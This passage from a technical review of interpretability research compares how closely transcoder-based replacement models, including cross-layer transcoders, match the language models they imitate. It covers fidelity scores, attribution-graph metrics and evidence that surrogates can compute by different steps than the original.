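Their method also loses some of the benefits of transcoders. To find which heads carry an edge, they would have to separate all the routes through attention, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But this puts the original MLPs back in the computation, so effects through them are no longer linear. The SAE encoders are also not part of a replacement model, since the team uses them only to infer which features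 are active in the original. The new graphs explain attention better, but their account of the MLPs may hold only very close to the prompt.

Explanations of individual prompts can also suggest the wrong general rule. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined Haiku's heads on a broad range of text. None of the examples that most strongly activated the "answer selection" head were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have a more general role of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. Another head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Query-key attributions on single examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

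Other researchers replace attention as well as the MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention layers, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders, and Neuronpedia can now draw graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with nodes for both.

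*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes a way to do this for GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder. The first reproduces every head's queries and keys, using about 10 to 20 active features per token. The second replaces the part of attention that determines what information a head copies, and the third replaces the MLPs. An attention score in this model is mostly a sum over pairs of query and key features, so the readable features produce the attention pattern themselves. But the softmax is nonlinear, so the features' effects on the pattern don't add up as simply as the edges in a frozen graph.

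Replacing more of the network can also introduce more error. Before settling on SAEs, Kamath and colleagues tried a transcoder-like substitute for attention layers, but its errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that avoids this problem by not using a replacement model. It uses a single run of the original model to look for the low-dimensional signals that cause an attention head to attend to a pair of tokens.

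### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues would ultimately like a map of the connections between features that holds for all prompts, and the fixed weights between transcoder features seem to offer one. For a cross-layer transcoder, the "virtual weight" between two features is

V(s→t) = (sum of dₛ over the layers from s up to t) · eₜ

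The sum includes the source's decoder vectors for its own layer and every later layer before the target's. It covers only the direct path through the residual stream, because the paths through attention change with the prompt.

Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Feature vectors overlap in the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them without ever being active together. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. The team also checked the weights of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text.

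To filter out such connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. For the game feature, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero however important the connection is. The adjustment can also push a tiny weight up the ranking just because its two features often occur together.

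The results were clearer when the team kept only the features active on two-digit addition, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

More recent work at Anthropic, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), measured how much of the remaining difficulty is due to interference. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight had an effect, it made the prediction worse.

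Harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone did not separate them from useful ones. Ranking weights by their effect on the model's output probabilities worked better. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But even without the interference, the helpful weights left in the map would outnumber the original transformer's parameters. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would make the map smaller.

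## How closely do replacement models match their originals?

A local replacement model matches the original exactly because it includes error terms. To learn how much the features do by themselves, researchers either remove the error terms or calculate how much of the result depends on them. They use several measures and tend to call all of them "fidelity", although the same replacement model can score well on one and badly on another. In published results, replacement models agree with the original on anywhere from half to nearly all of the test prompts, and much of that variation probably comes from how the teams tested.

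### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error compares each surrogate layer with the MLP it imitates, using inputs from the original network. The usual version divides the squared error by the variation in the true outputs:

normalised error = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

The sums run over tokens, and ȳ is the MLP's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Some papers report the "explained variance" instead, which is 1 minus this score.

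Because the errors are squared, the result depends mostly on the largest parts of the output, whether or not later layers use them. It also depends on which tokens are in the test. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained transcoders for the text-to-image model FLUX.1[schnell]. The transcoders' errors were between 0.04 and 0.30 for the MLPs that process the image, but only 0.001 to 0.011 for those that process the prompt. *DifFRACT* attributes this difference to the prompt MLPs changing their input less. But FLUX also pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the prompt data was padding, which is presumably easier to predict than words.

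### Comparing the outputs

A more direct test is to replace all the MLPs at once, leave out the error terms, and see what the model predicts. The simplest measure is how often its most likely next token matches the original's. This test is hard because a mistake in any layer can change the prediction. But only the top token counts, so a team can raise the match rate by choosing prompts with an obvious continuation.

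The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the whole distribution into account:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the original's probability for each token and q is the replacement model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The two measures can disagree, as these made-up cases with only two possible tokens show:

| Original's probabilities | Replacement's probabilities | Same top token? | KL divergence (nats) |
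|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.40 | Yes | 0.23 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | No | 0.0008 |

The first case counts as a full match despite the replacement model's much lower confidence, and the second counts as a miss although the models are nearly identical.

Training a replacement model to reduce the KL divergence between its outputs and the original's doesn't necessarily produce better explanations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried this with skip transcoders for GPT-2 in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by researchers at five organisations. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the average reconstruction error hardly changed (0.226 to 0.230). But the replacement score, which measures how much of an attribution graph the features account for, fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The team thought that giving reconstruction more weight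 during training might have prevented this drop.

### Scoring an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for attribution graphs. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

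The four-node graph from the previous section is small enough to score by hand. The feature receives 3 from the token and 1 from the error node, so the token's share is 0.75. The output receives 4 from the feature and 1 from the error node, so the feature's share is 0.8. Only one path leads from the token to the output, and its strength is the product of the shares:

replacement score = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

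The error node has the other 0.4. Half of that goes straight to the output, and half goes through the feature.

For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, its influence on the output:

completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit, and the gap widens as paths get longer. If every node on a path gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.8 however long the path is, but the replacement score is 0.64 for a path of two steps and 0.41 for a path of four. Anything that shortens the paths therefore raises the replacement score, even if no node is better explained.

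This seems to be most of what happened in one example from Ameisen and colleagues, where their 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph built with a CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the graph built with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), but their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. If every step lost an equal share to error nodes, paths of about two steps for the CLT and four for the PLTs would produce these numbers. The team found similar average path lengths, 2.3 and 3.7, in graphs for an analogy about capital cities. For a similar prompt about Copenhagen, the PLT graph contained a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter paths come from the cross-layer connections, which the designers added.

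Both scores also count edges through frozen attention in full, so the "Aunt Sally" graph could score very well even though it leaves out why the heads attended to that name.

Shabalin and Piotrowski group the replacement score, despite its name, with reconstruction error and use the word "replacement" only for comparisons of the whole model's output. This distinction makes sense because every activation in an attribution graph comes from a run of the original model, so a graph score doesn't measure how the surrogate performs on inputs altered by its own earlier mistakes.

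### The March 2025 baseline

Ameisen and colleagues ran that harder test on their 18-layer model. They replaced all its MLPs, let attention run normally and added no error terms. The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. To filter out easy tokens, the team kept only those the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

The replacement model built with the largest CLT (10 million features) chose the same token as the original on 50% of these prompts. The original was right on all of them, so the replacement model was right half the time. It would probably have agreed more often on ordinary text, where many tokens are nearly certain. Agreement rose with the size of the CLT, and CLTs did better than PLTs.

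The same CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features in total and 235 active per token, but its error was 21.7%. So the CLT for the more capable model was both less accurate and less sparse. Larger CLTs may close the gap, because error and the number of active features both fell as Haiku's CLTs grew. On the 18-layer model, though, each increase in size improved the graph scores by less than the one before.

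### Why small errors grow

An average error of 11.5% may not sound large enough to change half of the answers, but each layer passes its error on to the next. Let δₗ be the difference between the two models' residual streams as they enter layer l. After that layer, the difference is

δₗ₊₁ = δₗ + rₗ + εₗ

where εₗ is the error the surrogate would make even on the correct input, and rₗ is the further change in the layer's output because its input is already wrong. The old error stays in the residual stream unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

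Suppose each of 18 layers adds one unit of new error. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their combined length is typically about 4 units. If they all point the same way, the total is 18 units. If each layer also enlarges the error it receives by a tenth, the total is about 46 units.

Thresholds can make rₗ large. In the two-layer example from earlier, a feature had a reading of 2 and a threshold of 1.5, and supplied the whole prediction for both MLPs. If earlier errors had lowered its reading to 1.4, it would have switched off and both predictions would have dropped to zero. Attention can behave similarly, because a small change in the scores may make a head copy from a different word. The surrogate also wasn't trained on inputs disturbed in this way.

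An experiment on an image classifier fits this account. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position. Results were similar for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Compounding errors may not be the whole explanation, since the paper also suggests that the early layers' processing of image patches is especially hard to replace.

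Errors have even more chances to build up in an image generator, because the network runs several times to turn noise into a picture. When Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 of FLUX's MLPs without error terms and ran all four steps, the pictures kept their overall composition and object positions, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

### Why later figures can't be ranked

Several teams have since published numbers that look better than the 2025 baseline. One of the highest comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Qwen3 models store and retrieve facts for an AI agent. Before tracing any circuits, the researchers checked how often their replacement models agreed with the originals.

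| Source | Original model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | Top token, excluding easy tokens | 50% agreement |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | Graph for one prompt | Replacement 0.61, completeness 0.80 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Attribution graphs | Replacement about 0.8, completeness about 0.95 |
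| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Top token on structured prompts | 97.3% to 98.7% agreement |
| Mazur and colleagues | FLUX.1[schnell] | Similarity of generated images | 0.78 |

Ranking the two projects would be misleading because the order depends on the measure. Draye and colleagues' replacement score of about 0.8 is well above 0.61, but their CLTs explained only 70% to 80% of the variance, an error at least 1.7 times that of the 18-layer CLT. The projects also used different models and prompts. One of the graphs that Draye and colleagues show, with a score of 0.77, is for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', which is simpler to complete than a sentence about patent examiners. Even the first token of a prompt can affect the score. Lindsey and colleagues had to add an extra token to the start of their GPT-2 prompts because the model's very large activations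 at the first position distorted the scores.

Mao and colleagues' highest figure, 98.7%, is for both the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter model. They used 50 prompts for each of three memory operations, so these two models had 148 matches out of 150, and the two models between them in size had 146. Each prompt ended partway through a fixed output format, and for one operation the model had only to choose among "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" and "NONE". The test may have contained many easy tokens, which Ameisen and colleagues had deliberately removed from theirs.

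A more serious doubt about the 98.7% is that Mao and colleagues don't say whether they left the error terms in. The average KL divergence for the smallest model was 0.0004, about 500 times lower than the 0.20 that Lindsey and colleagues reached on GPT-2 after training to reduce it. Predictable prompts would account for some of the difference, but the match is still surprisingly close for a model with all 28 MLPs replaced and nothing added back. With error terms, the match should be exact apart from rounding. Rounding can have a visible effect. When Mazur and colleagues used a local replacement model for the first of FLUX's four steps, the similarity to the original's final output was 0.985 instead of 1.

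If the error terms were present, the 98.7% agreement is almost no evidence of the transcoders' quality. Mao and colleagues detected no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model, which is one of the paper's main findings, and they cite the high agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That argument works only if the transcoders produced the agreement without the error terms.

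The FLUX figure of 0.78 is the average cosine similarity between the two models' final outputs, just before the software decodes them into pictures. Outputs that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated directions score about 0. This score can't be converted into a percentage of matching tokens. The replacement was also partial, because Mazur and colleagues left the MLPs in the last 41 of FLUX's 57 blocks unchanged.

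Comparable measurements on large models would be more useful than any of these, but they are scarce. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that open circuit research on models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, and that a shortage of open transcoders holds back work on larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski's October 2026 study covers Gemma 3 27B and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. They also train corrections to their replacement models on both reconstruction error and KL divergence, so that training does not improve one without regard to the other.

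### Fidelity at what cost in sparsity?

Replacing each MLP with an exact copy of itself would give a perfect score on all of these measures, but the copy would be no easier to interpret than the original. A fidelity score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features and some measure of how interpretable they are.

Ameisen and colleagues used a version of this idea as a baseline. They kept the original neurons but set any activation below a threshold to zero. Raising the threshold leaves fewer active neurons, which are easier to interpret because strong activations tend to have clearer meanings, but it also makes the model's predictions worse. For the graph comparisons, they chose a threshold at which the neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features in their smallest dictionaries, according to automated tests.

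On the 18-layer model, CLTs did better than PLTs on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated measures of readability. Both did much better than the thresholded neurons at every threshold. Moving from PLTs to CLTs also improved the graph scores more than any increase in dictionary size did.

Other comparisons make the advantage of CLTs look smaller. Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs with roughly equal numbers of parameters on GPT-2. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores at a given sparsity, but the PLTs weren't dramatically worse. In the image classifier, the two were nearly equal. The neuron baseline may also be worth re-examining, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many recurring transcoder features match single neurons.

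Skip connections let a feature's effect pass through later MLPs, so they could offer the benefits of a CLT with fewer resources. On GPT-2, they reduced reconstruction error, but Lindsey and colleagues found that they generally lowered the replacement score, except when very few features were active. This is probably because the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers as well as features. Anything the skip connection predicts correctly improves reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from features improves the replacement score. On a small Llama model, skip connections helped overall, though less than a CLT did.

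Two transcoders can also have the same error but differ greatly in how many active features someone has to read. Mazur and colleagues trained some of their transcoders with information about the current step of image generation, and some without. For the prompt MLP at layer 12, both versions reached an error of 0.0013, but the version with this information used 23 active features per token, while the other used 109.

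Researchers face the same trade-off again when they prune a graph. Pruned nodes count as errors in the completeness score, so each cut makes the graph shorter and less complete. For the acronym prompt used earlier to compare pruning thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues' completeness scores fall along with the node counts:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
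| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Training a sparser transcoder and pruning more afterwards are partly interchangeable ways to get a small graph. When Lindsey and colleagues varied both, they got the best replacement scores for a given final size by training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted in the finished graph, then pruning the rest. So a transcoder with few active features (a low L0) is not always the best starting point for a small graph. The score for an unpruned graph also overstates how much the pruned graph explains. In the default acronym graph, about 30% of the weighted input to the nodes comes from errors or from features that pruning removed.

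## Can a surrogate match a network and still compute differently?

A surrogate can reproduce a network's activations almost perfectly and still compute them by different steps. For example, two sorting programs can return the same ordered list for every input, although one swaps neighbouring items and the other merges lists it has already sorted. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which a surrogate uses the same steps as the network, and a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee it.

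Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that interpretability researchers began to face this problem in 2024, when they moved from SAEs to transcoders, and that he and others underestimated how big a change it was. An SAE only describes what a vector contains, so the description is valid if its features are readable and add up to the vector. A transcoder describes a computation, so it can have readable features and make accurate predictions on the training text but still have the wrong mechanism. It may then behave differently from the original on unfamiliar inputs.

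Olah calls his note very preliminary and compares it to results shown at a lab meeting. Its main example is small enough to check by hand.

### A memory that the original lacks

The network in the example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the neurons in the formula. He then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, using the list

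p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

This time the transcoder also learned a feature that fires on p and outputs p:

p · ReLU(s(p · x) − b)

where s and b are constants. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original network contains nothing like it, because it handles p in the same way as any other list.

The sparsity penalty accounts for the difference. The original network's method needs three active features on p, one for each 1. With the tanh penalty described earlier, c = 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, their total penalty is 3λ tanh(1), or about 2.28λ. The datapoint feature produces the same output alone with a decoder vector of length √3, so its penalty is λ tanh(√3), or about 0.94λ. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, whether datapoint features formed depended on the product of the two.

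The ordinary features for the first three numbers changed too, so that they no longer fired on p. A simplified version shows what this does to other inputs. Let s = 1 and b = 2, let the feature for the first number read x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃, and let the features for the second and third numbers follow the same pattern. For lists without negative numbers, the first three outputs are then:

| Input | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
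|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The transcoder is exact on a list with a single 1 and on p, but wrong on a list with two 1s. If most numbers in the training data are zero, lists with two 1s are rare and hardly affect the average error.

Ordinary training text also contains passages that recur many times, such as software licences. Olah notes that language models very likely memorise some of them, and a transcoder should then have features for them. But a researcher who finds such a feature can't tell from the feature alone whether the original model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

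### Matching the response to small changes

The two mechanisms in the example give the same output for p but respond differently to a small change in it. If the first number in p rises from 1 to 1.1, the first three outputs of the original become (1.1, 1, 1). Those of the simplified transcoder become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because a single feature produces all three.

A layer's Jacobian records these responses in a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. At p, the original's Jacobian for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the transcoder's has 1s everywhere. Comparing Jacobians is more informative than comparing weights directly, because reordering a ReLU layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what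 the layer computes or its Jacobian.

Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. In the example it is 6, even though the prediction error on p is zero. Computing whole Jacobians would take a huge amount of compute, so he multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the ordinary features stayed slightly distorted.

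A transcoder might learn to satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. A feature with very large weights and a very negative offset is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it can change the Jacobian a lot. Olah expects the tanh penalty to reduce this problem.

A perfect match may not be desirable. If the original network stores a concept across ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one strong response for the active concept and nine weak ones for the others. The weak responses are a side effect of superposition, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be harder to interpret without describing the mechanism any better.

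A sparse transcoder also can't match the Jacobian perfectly. As explained earlier for skip transcoders, k active features allow a response along at most k directions. If the MLP's responses along independent directions have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, then the highest possible cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is

√[(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)]

For example, if an MLP responded equally along 1,000 directions, a transcoder with 50 active features could score at most √0.05, or about 0.22. Real MLPs respond more strongly along some directions than others, so the maximum score is higher but still below 1.

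The measured similarity scores for real language models are low. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a score of about 0.3 for a transcoder in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and other layers behaved similarly. Because of the ceiling, 0.3 doesn't mean the transcoder captures 30% of the mechanism. Their comparison between features is more informative. Features that closely match single neurons reached 0.3 by themselves, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. The other features improve the transcoder's predictions but account for very little of how the MLP responds to small changes.

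In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoders with MOLT, in which each active component is a whole linear transformation and so can respond along many directions. On the 18-layer research model, MOLT's Jacobians were substantially closer to the original's than the transcoders' were at the same L0. The transcoders' Jacobians seemed to match the original's less well as the transcoders grew, although larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error. If this holds more widely, enlarging a transcoder could make it reproduce the original's outputs more accurately but compute them less faithfully.

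The same update suggests why. Transcoders learned addition as a large set of separate cases, such as the 6 + 9 feature described earlier. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a few simple transformations can handle many sums. A transcoder that learns separate cases can therefore give the right sums without capturing that structure.

### Comparing features with known neurons

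In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which features a transcoder should find. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) addresses this with a small language model whose own neurons can serve as ground truth. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any token, so the MLP's output is always a sum of eight known vectors.

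The team trained a transcoder on the middle layer with the same width and number of active features as the MLP, so it could in principle have copied the MLP exactly. Its reconstruction error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between each true neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse, with an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465.

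The 0.709 probably makes the transcoder look somewhat worse than it is. The average weights all of the model's neurons equally, including the roughly 3.5% that almost never fire. A transcoder can miss these without much effect on its error, so even under conditions this favourable, an error of 1% is weak evidence that it has captured the rarer parts of a mechanism.

### Two steps turned into one

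Olah gives a reason to expect the problem to be limited. Researchers replace a network one step at a time, and each transcoder has to predict the original's state after a single nonlinear operation. Similarly, if two sorting programs had to have matching memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken this safeguard. A CLT still has to predict the output of every MLP, but it doesn't have to compute a later MLP's output from that MLP's input. For example, features from the first layer can write the correct output for the tenth layer's MLP.

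Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested whether a CLT would use this freedom. They built a two-layer network by hand to decide whether

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

is true, where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

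If a and b differ, then either e or f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream, so we can be certain that the network first compares each pair, then combines the comparisons.

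The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers directly. The other four activated when a pair of inputs was the same, and corrected the outputs. The CLT is therefore a lookup table, and a graph of it would show the inputs producing e, f, g, h and i in parallel, with no path from the comparisons to the final result.

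A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did learn the second step. Its second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. Both surrogates had perfect fidelity on every possible input, so no reconstruction score could distinguish them.

### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The CLT's training loss favours the lookup table. In the earlier worked example, one feature that wrote to two layers already had a lower penalty than two separate features, and the gap widens with more layers. If a feature writes to n layers with decoder vectors of length 1, those vectors joined together have length √n, and the penalty is λ tanh(c√n · a), where a is now the feature's activation. Using a separate feature for each layer costs nλ tanh(c · a). With c and a both equal to 1, the penalties, as multiples of λ, are:

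| Layers written to | One feature | A separate feature for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 12.19 |

Once a feature is active, extending it to a second layer adds 0.13, while activating another feature adds 0.76. The extension adds less for strongly active features, because their tanh is already close to 1. At an activation of 3, it adds less than 0.005. In a CLT that fixes the number of active features, as TopK does, extra decoders don't count toward that number.

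Some of this saving is intended. If several layers in a row build up the same concept, a single feature can reasonably describe what they do together. But the loss also rewards a single feature when one layer uses an intermediate result from another, as long as the outputs are right.

The number of features needed somewhat limits these shortcuts. The lookup table in the example needed one feature for each of the four true inputs. With ten pairs instead of two, the same kind of table would need 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be impractical for the much more varied inputs of a language model, which might force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

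One suggestion is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to n layers counts as n instead of √n. An informal trial of this on Qwen 3 found little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. The tanh may be the reason, because if the sum is still inside it, the penalty for a strongly active feature still levels off at λ, however many decoders the feature has. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, say five. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but features could still skip steps within that range.

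### Evidence from language models

If CLTs skip steps in real language models, they should have more active features in their early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The team also trained the PLTs jointly, but these had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the CLT's imbalance probably comes from its cross-layer connections.

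They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using existing transcoders. With the CLT, nearly all of the positive contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers, whereas with PLTs the cumulative share rose fairly steadily across layers. But different teams had trained the two surrogates, so the cross-layer connections may not explain the whole difference.

Neither result shows that the CLTs are wrong. By convention, a CLT feature belongs to the layer it reads from, even if it writes to all the later ones. If GPT-2 repeated a concept in every layer, a faithful CLT would also put that concept in an early layer.

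The pattern also varies between CLTs. In the pooled CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen, the number of active features peaked in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. The early layers still had more active features than their difficulty would suggest. Layer 3 averaged 13.8, almost as many as the hardest layers, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to how little the decoders are penalized. The last layers had few because earlier features already supply part of their output, although several of these layers are moderately hard to reconstruct. Qwen therefore shows some shift towards early layers, but far less than the concentration in the Gemma graphs.

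Shabalin and Piotrowski add a preliminary result from open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the connections are unfaithful, but the evidence is weak because a concept that several layers build together wouldn't match a single neuron even in a faithful CLT.

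The most concrete case is Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT licence, where it correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell", and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they produce "sell", which suggests that Gemma combines general grammar with a memorised correction. In the CLT graph, the important features connect mostly to features in the first two layers, many of which identify particular tokens, so the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

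The verb-list features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. When the team suppressed these features on the licence, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Suppressing them on a made-up licence also moved the predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing". The team found no corresponding group of features in the CLT.

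These experiments show that the verb-list features affect Gemma's predictions and aren't specific to one memorised passage. They don't prove that Gemma computes "sell" in the way the PLT graph suggests. The true circuit is unknown, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT's memorisation account may be correct and that the PLT's intermediate step may be an artefact. This particular CLT may also have failed to learn the verb-list features, and another CLT might have them.

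### Does it matter if the answers agree?

One reply to the XOR experiment is that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. If so, the experiment should also have tested the surrogates on values other than 1 and −1, to see whether the CLT did worse than the PLT. On this view, a lookup table that always agreed with the original network would be a perfectly good explanation.

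In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on tasks that included matching nested brackets and completing computer code. They then simplified the models' internal representations with standard methods, such as reducing the number of dimensions, and compared the simplified models with the originals. The two agreed closely on familiar kinds of input, but less on bracket structures and nesting depths missing from training and on unfamiliar programming languages.

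Sometimes the simplified model generalised worse than the original, and sometimes it generalised better. The second mismatch can be just as misleading, because someone who studied only the simplified model would conclude that the original could handle inputs on which it fails. The experiments didn't use transcoders, so they don't show how often this happens with replacement models. But with both kinds of model, researchers infer from a match on familiar data that the simpler model describes the original.

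Lange and colleagues agree that tests on new inputs would be useful, but they regard faithfulness as a stronger requirement. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in schools. Both would give the correct answer for every pair of numbers, even though they compute it differently. This difference is what matters to someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through intermediate steps or recalls a stored answer.

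The disagreement gets smaller if "new inputs" includes changes made inside the network. In the XOR network, e, g and i are all 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. If a researcher then sets e to 0 before the second layer uses it, the original's final result falls to 0, but the CLT's stays at 1 because a first-layer feature has already determined it. The two models agree on all 16 ordinary inputs, but anyone who used the CLT to predict how editing e would change the original's behaviour would get the wrong answer.

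### Testing a graph by intervention

Experiments of this kind, such as suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku, are the main check on attribution graphs.

Removing a CLT feature is difficult because subtracting its contribution at every layer it writes to could remove the same effect twice. For example, a feature that reads at layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original network, part of what happens at layer 3 may be a consequence of what happened at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the original network run normally from there.

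Some predictions are almost bound to pass this test. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. With the attention pattern frozen, the edge from A to B is a fixed linear effect, so subtracting A's contribution from the residual stream will almost automatically lower B's input. The predictions about C and the word are the real test, because those effects pass through the original network's own MLPs.

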